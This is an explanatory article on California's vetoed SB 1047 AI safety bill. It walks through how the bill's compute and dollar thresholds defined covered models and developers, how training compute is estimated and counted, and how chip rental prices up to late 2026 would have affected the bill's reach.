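# How California's SB 1047 defined covered models, their derivatives and their developers

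## What SB 1047 was and why its duties depended on a definition

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies training the largest AI models. It was meant to keep those models from causing or enabling catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that disables critical infrastructure. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Because it never became law, no court or agency interpreted its terms, and the remaining sources are the bill's text, the committee analyses and the public arguments about it.

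The bill's safety duties fell on the "developer" of a "covered model", which it defined by how much computation went into training the model and what that computation would cost. A company would have had to take a long list of precautions if its model met the definition, but would have had almost no duties if the model fell just short.

### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), shows that support narrowed as the bill advanced. The Senate passed an early text by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly then amended it five times and passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting. The Senate had to vote again on the Assembly's changes and accepted them by 30 to 9 the next day. The governor received the bill on 9 September.

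Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, which in California means that they promoted the bill alongside the legislator who carried it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Their joint press release on the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists among the bill's supporters the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, also opposed it.

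Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California should act before a catastrophe but objected, among other things, to singling out models by their size and cost. The legislature could have overridden the veto with two thirds of both houses, but CalMatters (2024), a California news organisation, noted that this had not happened since 1979. The bill's 30 votes in the 40-seat Senate would have been enough, but its 48 votes in the 80-seat Assembly were six short of the 54 needed.

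### What a developer of a covered model would have owed

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to write and follow a safety and security protocol, test whether its model could cause grave harm, remain able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours.

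Each of these duties depended on the terms "developer" and "covered model". A developer had to have the protocol and the shutdown capability in place before it began training a covered model. It had to assess whether the model could cause grave harm before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The clauses on audits and incident reports both open with the words "a developer of a covered model". The bill's central prohibition barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or a derivative of one, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm".

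The bill used "critical harm" to mean mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, or comparably grave harm, of the kinds it listed. This term also depended on the definition of a covered model, because a harm counted only if a covered model or a derivative of one had caused or materially enabled it. If someone had built a chemical weapon with help only from a smaller model that was not derived from a covered one, any resulting mass casualties would not have been a critical harm under the bill.

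The definition mattered outside the safety duties as well:

- Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity and business purpose of a customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model.
- Civil penalties for violations that caused harm, or an imminent threat to public safety, could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the covered model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost exactly $100 million on this measure, the ceilings would have been $10 million and $30 million.
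- The whistleblower clause reached a little further. It protected employees who reported dangers from any AI model, covered or not, but it bound only developers of covered models and their contractors.

A developer had to have its protocol in place before training started, so it needed to be able to work out from the definition in advance whether the finished model would count. Before training, a developer can estimate from its plans how much computation the run will use and what that computation would cost to rent, but it cannot yet test the model's abilities.

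### Weights, training and the counting of operations

A modern AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that uses them. When a user types a question, the software turns the text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights in many stages, and converts the result back into text. The bill similarly defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

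Training sets the weights, which typically start as random values. The software shows the model a piece of data, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and has it predict what is missing. The software then measures the error, works out which way to adjust each weight to reduce it, adjusts them all slightly, and moves on to the next piece. For a large language model, this process repeats over trillions of words.

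Training a model consists of arithmetic operations, and the bill counted them. An operation is one step by a computer chip, such as a single multiplication or addition. It may be an integer operation, on whole numbers, or a floating-point operation, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Documents about the bill often shorten the unit to FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it, and the bill's main threshold was 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion.

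Under the bill's definition, a computing cluster had to have a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full theoretical speed, the smallest qualifying cluster would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed. At 40 percent of it, reaching the threshold would take about 29 days.

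Developers can do this work on their own machines or on rented ones. Cloud computing companies rent out time on specialised chips in their data centres, usually by the hour. This rental market gives a quantity of computation a rough market price, even when a developer owns its chips. The bill used that price to convert a number of operations into a dollar amount.

Fine-tuning means further adjusting a trained model's weights by training it on additional data. A company might fine-tune a general model on medical records to make it better at medical questions, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. Fine-tuning normally takes far less computation than the original training.

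Who can fine-tune a model depends largely on who holds the weights. Some developers keep them private and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish them, so that anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and modify the model, which is then called open-weight. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis written for a hearing on 18 June, noted that outside experts can examine an open model, but people with bad intentions can alter it more easily. Open weights also made the bill's definitions harder to write, because the person who changed a model could have no connection to the company that trained it. The shutdown duty therefore covered only models and copies that the developer controlled.

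### Why the bill looked at the size of training runs

Counting operations can help pick out dangerous software because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. A bigger training run generally means more weights, more data, or both. Extra weights let a model represent more patterns, and extra data gives it more patterns to learn.

Wiener argued for the threshold of 10^26 operations in a statement included in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April. He said that the average performance of AI models is predictably related to the computation used to train them, while performance on individual tasks also tends to rise, but less predictably. The largest models then had probably used only about 10^25 operations, and safety tests suggested that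 they did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs that much larger models might. He therefore considered 10^26 a sensible point at which to start testing, because it was just beyond anything that developers and auditors had experience with.

Wiener argued only that nobody could rule out danger at 10^26 operations without looking, not that a model becomes dangerous at that point. The relationship between training compute and capability is also an observed tendency, and two models with the same compute can differ a good deal depending on their data and training methods. Still, the threshold explains why the bill's supporters could describe its reach as narrow. The Assembly committee put the most advanced models of June 2024 at roughly a tenth of the threshold, and wrote that the bill dealt with models so advanced that "they are not yet known to exist".

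### Where the figure of 10^26 came from

President Joe Biden had used the number before Wiener did, in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI (Federal Register, 2023). The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing powerful general models that could have military as well as civilian uses. The companies had to report their training activities, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of tests in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

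The order told the Secretary to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions that determined which models fell under this requirement to report to the federal government. Until the Secretary did so, the requirement applied to any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", which is how that figure entered American policy. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

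SB 1047 copied the order's phrase about computing power word for word, and the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill used the same threshold. The drafters seem to have borrowed the cluster definition too, since both texts specify a networking speed of 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. But the final bill omits the order's lower threshold for biological models and adds a cost test. The larger change was that crossing the threshold in California would have brought audits, a duty of care and possible penalties.

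Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14148*, revoked Biden's order, including the federal trigger, on 20 January 2025, less than four months after SB 1047 failed. Had the bill become law, the revocation would not by itself have changed the state threshold, because the bill stated the number in its own text and did not refer to the order. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, as Michigan Public reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes that order's category of "covered frontier models", a federal term separate from SB 1047's "covered models".

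### The definitions at a glance

Under the final bill, a model could become a covered model through original training or through fine-tuning of a model that was already covered. Either way, it had to pass both a compute test, based on the number of operations used, and a dollar test, based on the cost of those operations at average market prices for cloud computing. Unmodified copies of a covered model, and versions with lesser changes, were covered model derivatives instead.

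| What someone does | Compute test | Dollar test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million | Covered model |
| Fine-tunes a covered model heavily | At least 3×10^25 operations | More than $10 million | New covered model |
| Fine-tunes a copy of a covered model less heavily | No more than 3×10^25 operations | More than $10 million, as written | Covered model derivative |
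| Copies a covered model, combines a copy with other software, or modifies it without fine-tuning | None | None | Covered model derivative |

The developer was the person, usually a company, that performed the initial training of a covered model by either route in the first two rows. Making a derivative did not by itself make someone a developer. The operation counts were to stay fixed until 2027, when the state's Government Operations Agency would have started to revise them.

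### Versions of the text

The definitions changed repeatedly during 2024, and commentators often criticised or defended wording that the legislature had dropped by the time of the veto. FastDemocracy lists twelve versions. These are the ones that matter most for the definitions:

- **February:** the bill as introduced, 7 February 2024
- **April:** Senate amendments of 8, 16 and 30 April
- **Early June:** the first Assembly amendments, 5 June
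- **Late June:** Assembly amendments of 20 June
- **August:** Assembly amendments of 19 and 22 August
- **Enrolled:** the final text that went to the governor, dated 3 September

The other three versions date from 20 March, 16 May and 3 July.

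## Covered model: more than 10^26 operations of training

The bill's definition of a covered model begins with a compute test for newly trained models, at section 22602(e)(1)(A)(i) of the California Legislature's enrolled text. An artificial intelligence model met this test if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The model also had to pass the dollar test in the same clause.

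### What each phrase covered

The bill defined artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. The definition did not require a model to be good at many different tasks, so a weather model or a chess program would have counted if its training had passed both tests. The EU's AI Act is narrower in this respect. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, but only if the model is general-purpose. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give chess and weather models as examples that fall outside that category. The difference would have mattered little in 2024, when the frontier models that the California Senate Judiciary Committee named as examples (GPT-4,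 Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra) were all general-purpose.

The words "trained using" mean that only operations performed during training count toward the threshold. A model also performs operations when it answers users, but these do not change its weights, so heavy use alone would not have taken a model past the threshold. The bill did not define training, but it described weights as "adjusted through training", which suggests that training includes at least every process that changes them.

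"Greater than" means that a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations would not have exceeded the threshold, though this has no practical importance because nobody can measure a training run so finely. More importantly, the bill treated all operations alike, whatever their numerical precision. Chips calculate faster and more cheaply when they store numbers with fewer digits, but multiplying two such numbers is still one operation, so a developer could not have reduced its count by switching to less precise arithmetic. The European Commission has the same rule and states it explicitly.

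### Estimating training compute

Developers do not count operations one by one. For a large language model they can estimate the total from two numbers that they choose before training starts:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each weight requires for each token. To make a prediction, the software multiplies the weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working backwards from the error to find how to adjust the weight takes about twice as many, or four more.

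Here are three hypothetical models on either side of the threshold:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | More than 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10^25 | No |
| 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 9.6×10^25 | No |
| 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02×10^26 | Yes |

The 405-billion-parameter model reaches 38 percent of the threshold. Its developer would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross it at the same size. The trillion-parameter model crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so a developer could have changed its legal position by training on 6 percent more data.

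The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so counting all of them overestimates the compute. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists complex architectures among the difficulties of estimating compute and notes the need for standard methods.

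A developer can also estimate its training operations from its hardware. The Commission's second formula multiplies the number of chips by their running time in seconds, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's worked examples assumes a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 50 percent of that speed. At that rate, 25,000 chips would take about 94 days to perform 10^26 operations.

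These methods give estimates, and the Commission accepts any figure that the company believes to be accurate within 30 percent. SB 1047 had no such margin. The enrolled clause contains the words "as reasonably assessed by the developer", but they follow the passage on market prices and most naturally apply to the cost, as they clearly do in the fine-tuning clause. On that reading, a developer that honestly estimated 9×10^25 operations but actually used 1.05×10^26 would have exceeded the compute threshold, even though its error was well within the Commission's margin.

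### Which operations count

The formula gives the compute for one training run, but a company may also use compute on earlier attempts that it abandons, on generating training data with other models, and on further training after the main run. SB 1047 did not specify which of this compute counted towards the 10^26 operations.

Developers usually follow the main training run with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Those adjustments are training on almost any reading of the bill. It is less clear whether the operations used to produce the attempts also count, although the adjustments depend on them.

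The operations in an abandoned training run probably don't count toward the threshold. If a developer discards the weights and starts again, it has not used the first run's operations to train the finished model, even if its engineers learned something from the failure. If the developer restarted from weights saved partway through, the operations that produced those weights would count, because they contributed to the final model.

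Synthetic data, meaning training material generated by an AI model, is the hardest case. The bill's text supports either counting or excluding the operations used to generate it. Generating the data changes no weights and looks like ordinary use of a model. But a developer that uses 10^25 operations to write practice problems for its next model is, in an everyday sense, using that computing power to train that model.

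If a developer released a model after 8×10^25 operations and gave it another 3×10^25 six months later, the total would be 1.1×10^26, and the updated model would seem to be one "trained using" more than the threshold. A good reason to add the two rounds is that a company could otherwise have trained a model of any size without it ever becoming covered, by splitting the work into stages. The bill did define a developer by its "initial training" of a model, which might end at the first release. But the second round could not have counted as fine-tuning, because the bill's definition of fine-tuning applied only to models that were already covered or derived from covered ones.

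The Commission's guidelines settle most of these questions for European law. As a general rule, a company should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Everything it does to a model after the start of the large initial run, known as pre-training, belongs to the same model, both before and after release. The more specific rules include these:

- **Synthetic data:** the company counts the operations used to generate data that is not publicly accessible, including data it throws away. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts all 100.
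- **Merged models:** if it combines the weights of several models, it counts the training of all of them.
- **Failed experiments:** it can leave out work that helped only by teaching its staff something.
- **Supporting models:** it can leave out the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and of a larger model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one.
- **Testing:** it can leave out evaluations that do not improve the model.

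Researchers have proposed both narrower and broader counts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only pre-training, partly because regulators would otherwise have to re-measure models after fine-tuning and other later improvements, which is impractical. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything a project uses, except existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. SB 1047 had no exception for such risk-reducing work, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests would presumably have counted like any other training.

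The choice of rule can decide whether a model is covered. Imagine a project that uses 8.5×10^25 operations for pre-training, 0.8×10^25 for reinforcement learning, 1.2×10^25 for private synthetic data and 2×10^25 for a run that the company abandoned:

| What counts | Total | More than 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as in *Training Compute Thresholds* | 8.5×10^25 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9.3×10^25 | No |
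| The above and synthetic data, as under the Commission's guidelines | 1.05×10^26 | Yes |
| The whole project, as in *Practical Principles* | 1.25×10^26 | Yes |

The wording of SB 1047 fits the second and third rows best, which unfortunately give different answers.

This uncertainty would once have affected few models. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. At those shares, the other work could push a model past 10^26 operations only if pre-training had already used at least 9×10^25. Epoch AI adds that developers now rely heavily on synthetic data, reinforcement learning and similar methods, which can use significant compute and often go uncounted. The range of models whose status would have depended on the counting rule has therefore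 grown since 2024.

A court would also have had little outside guidance in the bill's first months. *Practical Principles* identifies only one earlier public set of guidelines for counting training compute, issued in 2024 by the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large technology companies. The Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* describes compute as a useful stand-in for capability until more direct measures mature.

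### Forecasting the total before training

Developers had to have a safety protocol and other protections in place before they began training a covered model, when it had used no operations. These duties could work only if a model counted as covered based on its developer's plans. Other parts of the bill support this reading. For instance, the definition of a full shutdown included stopping "the training of a covered model", which implies that a model can be covered before its training is complete.

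A company can usually forecast the total, because planning a run of this size involves reserving chips for weeks or months. The European Commission also relies on such forecasts. It expects companies to estimate their total before pre-training begins and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the European threshold. Companies that expect to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring their compute use and notify the Commission if they later exceed it or learn that they will.

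SB 1047 had no equivalent procedure for a plan that changed. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9×10^25 operations. It expects to stay below the threshold, so it writes no protocol. Near the end of the run the model is still improving, so the developer adds 2 trillion tokens and finishes at 1.02×10^26. If the model also passes the dollar test, it is a covered model, and its developer did not take the steps required before training.

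On a strict reading, the developer would have broken the law on the first day of the run, although nobody could have known it at the time. A more sensible reading is that the duties applied once the developer planned to exceed 10^26 operations. It would then have had to pause at 9×10^25 and put the protocol and protections in place before continuing. This reading fits the bill's reliance on plans, but it fits poorly with the words "before beginning to initially train", since training had begun weeks earlier. Later duties, such as assessing the model before release and hiring an auditor, would have applied on either reading.

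An earlier version of the bill, dated 16 April, let developers claim an exemption for covered models that they could show to be safe enough. It protected developers who claimed the exemption wrongly but in good faith, provided that they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they complied. This protection did not cover mistakes about whether a model was covered in the first place, and the legislature removed the exemption later that year.

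A cautious developer planning a run of 9×10^25 operations would probably have prepared as if the model were covered. Preparing meant writing a protocol and doing some security work that might prove unnecessary, but a developer that wrongly assumed its model wouldn't be covered might have had to interrupt an expensive run. The risk of a civil penalty was limited, because a penalty required harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

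### The dropped "similar performance" clause

For its first four months, the bill could also cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The February text included any model that could reasonably be expected to have "similar performance" to models above that threshold on the benchmarks commonly used for leading models. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Industry best practices and standard-setting organisations were to determine what counted as similar. The text also covered models that fell short on a specific benchmark but had similar general capability.

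By April the Senate had added a date to the comparison, so a model was now covered if its developer used enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to match or exceed a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that the bill included this alternative test because training was becoming more efficient, and a fixed number of operations might soon miss models powerful enough to cause critical harms.

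The clause would have held the required performance constant while the number of operations needed to reach it fell. If that number halved every year, for example, a model trained in 2025 would match the 2024 standard with 5×10^25 operations, one trained in 2026 with 2.5×10^25, and one trained in 2027 with 1.25×10^25. The 405-billion-parameter model described above, at 3.8×10^25, would have fallen outside the clause in 2025 but not if a company had trained it in 2026 with that year's methods. Within a few years, the clause could have covered companies with fairly modest budgets, whose models would by then have been well behind the leading ones.

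A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the definition gave developers "little to no certainty as to what this translates to in practice". It also predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The committee understood that it was difficult to set fixed limits for a changing technology, but it also found the definition unclear. It asked who would decide which benchmarks were common, and Wiener promised to work on the problem.

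When the Senate wrote the clause, no known model had passed 10^26 operations, so there was also nothing to compare with. Because the duties began before training, developers would have had to predict how their own model would perform against one that perhaps nobody had trained yet. If several companies did train models above 10^26 operations in 2024, the results might differ widely, and the clause did not specify whether to use the best, the worst or a typical one. A badly trained model could in principle have lowered the standard for everyone. Guidance from a regulator, such as a list of benchmarks and minimum scores, might have solved some of these problems, but developers would still have had to predict how their models would perform.

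The California Legislature's amendments of 5 June deleted the clause and added the dollar test in the same paragraph. The change gave developers a clearer rule and reversed the effect of technological progress on the bill's scope. Under the old clause, more efficient training would have brought smaller models under the bill. Under the new text, a model below 10^26 operations was outside the original-training test however capable it was, and falling prices could also exclude models above that number. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* quotes Wiener as saying that the bill focused on "the well-resourced developers of the largest and most powerful frontier models". The deleted clause would have served that aim less well over time.

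The change left out small but capable models. Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that better data and model designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of critical harm. The committee's solution was to let a state agency revise the number of operations from 2027.

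## Covered model: more than $100 million of computing at market prices

A new model trained with more than 10^26 operations was covered only if those operations cost more than $100 million when "calculated using the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". The Assembly added this cost requirement on 5 June 2024.

The definition in the California Legislature's enrolled text uses the cost of computing "as reasonably assessed by the developer" and specifies no price index or formula.

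### What the $100 million included

The test used the market rental price of the computing, regardless of what the developer actually spent. That price includes the chips, the electricity, the building and the cloud company's profit, because customers pay for them together. It doesn't include salaries or training data. If a company used $90 million of computing and spent another $60 million on staff and data, its model would not have been covered, even though the total was $150 million.

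If a company spent $60 million training a model on chips it had bought cheaply, the model would still pass the $100 million test if renting the same computation would have cost $120 million. The same would apply to a university using donated computing time.

Market prices are harder for a company to manipulate than its own accounts. The June amendments also used market prices to calculate civil penalties. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who analysed the bill in detail and supported it, praised this change in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024) because he thought it would prevent "Hollywood Accounting", the film industry's habit of arranging costs on paper to suit itself.

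The 5 June text referred to prices "at the time of training", which could be ambiguous for a run lasting several months. Later that month the legislature changed the phrase in the definition to "the start of training". A developer could then determine the price in time to meet the duties that applied before training. The penalty clause kept the older phrase, so a court might have used one price to decide whether a model was covered and another to calculate the fine.

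From 1 January 2026, the $100 million threshold would have risen each year with the California Consumer Price Index, rounded to the nearest $100. At 3 percent inflation, it would have reached $103 million after one adjustment and about $116 million after five. The bill does not specify whether a model that cost $101 million in 2025 would still be covered once the threshold reached $103 million. The most natural reading is that the threshold in force when training began would apply, since the computing is also priced as of that date.

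### The break-even price

Whether the dollar test made any difference depended on the price of computing. Dividing the two thresholds gives the price at which they coincide:

$100 million / 10^26 operations = $1 per 10^18 operations

When computing costs more than $1 per 10^18 operations, any model trained with more than 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the compute test alone decides whether it is covered. At lower prices, a model can exceed 10^26 operations and still cost less than $100 million, so the dollar test decides. At $0.50 per 10^18 operations, for instance, a model would need more than 2×10^26 operations to be covered.

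Cloud companies sell hours on chips, so the break-even has to be converted into an hourly price. The H100, a chip made by Nvidia and widely used for training in 2024, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which are numbers stored in 16 binary digits. At 40 percent of that peak, a plausible share because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, the calculation is:

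989×10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.42×10^18 operations per hour

The break-even is therefore about $1.42 per chip-hour. At this speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours.

Both the share of peak speed and the precision of the arithmetic change the result. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the break-even price:

| Share of peak speed | Break-even, 16-bit | Break-even, 8-bit |
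|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.07 per hour | $2.14 per hour |
| 40% | $1.42 per hour | $2.85 per hour |
| 50% | $1.78 per hour | $3.56 per hour |

Developers gain somewhat less from 8-bit arithmetic than the table suggests, because some training steps need more precise numbers. Lower precision still made each operation cheaper, so it could bring a model's computing cost below $100 million without reducing the operation count.

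The bill also did not specify whose efficiency to assume. Two companies could each train a model with 1.1×10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, at a market price of $1.50 per H100-hour, with one running its chips at 50 percent of peak speed and the other at 30 percent. If each prices the chip-hours it expects to use, the first calculates a cost of $93 million and the second $154 million, so only the less efficient company has a covered model. If both have to assume a typical efficiency of 40 percent, the cost is about $116 million for each and both models are covered. Assuming a typical efficiency fits the text a little better, because the cost in the clause is that of a "quantity of computing power", which is measured in operations. But a developer could reasonably answer that companies can buy operations only by the hour.

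### Chip rental prices since 2024

When the legislature added the dollar test, rough estimates of the cost of 10^26 operations fell on both sides of $100 million. Mowshowitz cited calculations by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who put the cost at $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, the chip that preceded the H100. Clark also expected Nvidia's next generation of chips to lower the cost much further.

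At that spring's contract prices for H100s, the lower estimate would require quite efficient training. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a page by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists $2.20 to $2.50 per hour for one-year contracts in the second quarter of 2024. At $2.20, $70 million buys about 32 million chip-hours. Each chip would have to perform 3.1×10^18 operations per hour, which is 88 percent of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic but a more realistic 44 percent in 8-bit.

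Chip rental prices fell until late 2025 and then rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a typical one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, because server costs had jumped and AI companies needed far more chips to serve their users. On-demand chips, which customers rent without a long commitment, were sold out.

In October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

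At 40 percent of peak speed, these prices give the following costs for 10^26 operations on H100s:

| Date and type of price | Price per hour | Cost, 16-bit | Cost, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2024, one-year contract | $2.20–2.50 | $154–176 million | $77–88 million |
| Second quarter of 2024, on demand | $3.90 | $274 million | $137 million |
| October 2025, one-year contract | $1.45–1.95 | $102–137 million | $51–68 million |
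| March 2026, one-year contract | $2.00–2.70 | $140–190 million | $70–95 million |
| October 2026, completed rentals | $2.74 | $192 million | $96 million |
| October 2026, advertised | $3.53 | $248 million | $124 million |

With 16-bit arithmetic, the compute test would have determined whether a model was covered in every row of the table. The lowest contract price in October 2025 came within 2 percent of the break-even price but did not cross it. With 8-bit arithmetic, the dollar test would have determined coverage at every contract price in the table.

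If the bill had been in force in October 2026, the compute test would have been the deciding one for a developer using H100s and 16-bit arithmetic, since 10^26 operations cost roughly twice the $100 million threshold. For a developer using 8-bit arithmetic, the deciding test would have depended on which of the two October prices it chose. Prices may have fallen since. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply towards the end of 2026.

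### One model, two defensible prices

The trillion-parameter model from the previous section, trained on 17 trillion tokens, used 1.02×10^26 operations, just enough to pass the compute test. Suppose its developer had planned to start training it in mid-October 2026 on H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak speed. The run would take about 36 million chip-hours. The model would not be covered at the price of completed rentals, which would bring the cost to $98 million, but it would be covered at the median advertised price, which would bring the cost to $126 million, even after an inflation adjustment of a few percent.

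Either price could be called an average market price. The index of completed rentals reflects what customers paid and gives more weight to larger rentals. But it covers only "neoclouds", the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, so it leaves out larger companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. The advertised median comes from 36 listings by 34 providers. Anyone can check these listings, but customers may not have paid the advertised prices. EconoTimes cautions against comparing the two figures directly, because they use different data and cover different periods.

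According to SemiAnalysis, most chips are rented under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more, and publicly posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved. On-demand chips are largely leftover capacity, and in early 2026 SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s or H200s, while a training run near the threshold needs many thousands for months. Contract prices are therefore probably the best guide to what such a run would cost. They are also the hardest for an outsider to verify, and they vary with contract length and the size of the advance payment.

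The choice of chip could matter even more than the choice of index. In spring 2026, the investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that a B200, the H100's much faster successor, had cost $2.31 per hour in early March on a market index. The H200, an H100 with more memory and the same peak speed, cost $0.28 less. The B200 peaks at about 2,250 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its break-even price at 40 percent of peak is about $3.24 per hour. The same run of 1.02×10^26 operations would have cost about $145 million at the H200's price and $73 million at the B200's.

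The developer could most easily justify using the price of the chips it planned to train on. But "cloud compute" might also mean the market as a whole, and a company training on its own custom chips might find no rental price for them. It would then have to choose a comparable chip, and that choice might determine whether the computing was valued at more than $100 million.

The starting date mattered just as much. Tunguz reported that the price of a B200 rose to $4.95 per hour within six weeks. At that price, the run would have cost about $156 million instead of $73 million. The bill would have covered a developer that began the run in late April but not one that began an identical run in early March. The clause tied the price to the start of training and did not specify an averaging period. A monthly or yearly average would have smoothed out such jumps.

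The words "reasonably assessed" would have given developers some protection in these cases. A court would probably have accepted a recognised index that the developer chose before training and applied consistently, even if another index gave a higher figure. It would have had more reason to doubt a developer that compared several indexes, chips and dates and then used a combination that put the cost just under $100 million. A cautious developer would have recorded its method, though the definition didn't require it.

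This room for choice mattered only near the threshold. With chips running at 40 percent of peak speed, training a model with 3×10^26 operations would have cost more than $100 million at every price quoted here. Even on B200s at the early March price, with 8-bit arithmetic, the cost would have been about $107 million.

### The dispute over "and"

Supporters presented the dollar test as a guarantee for small developers. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that the vast majority of AI startups, and everyone who only builds applications on existing models, would have few or no new duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded to fears about the cost to startups by noting that the bill covered only models with more than $100 million of computing, a figure that only the legislature could change.

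Mowshowitz agreed that the amendment made it absurd to claim that the bill would burden academics or small businesses, because a company that could put $100 million of computing into one model was hardly "the little guy". But he called the amendment "The Big Flip" and thought it severely weakened the bill.

The objection was to the word "and". The earlier text covered a model that met either the compute test or the "similar performance" clause, while the new text covered only a model that met both the compute test and the dollar test. As computing became cheaper, larger models would therefore fall outside the bill, and better training methods would make those models more capable for their size. Mowshowitz summed up the change as "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further".

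The effect is easy to calculate. With "and", a model has to pass whichever threshold is higher. If the legislature had joined the compute and dollar tests with "or" instead, passing the lower one would have been enough:

| Price per 10^18 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Threshold with "and" | Threshold with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 5×10^25 | 10^26 | 5×10^25 |
| $1.00 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
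| $0.50 | 2×10^26 | 2×10^26 | 10^26 |
| $0.10 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^26 |

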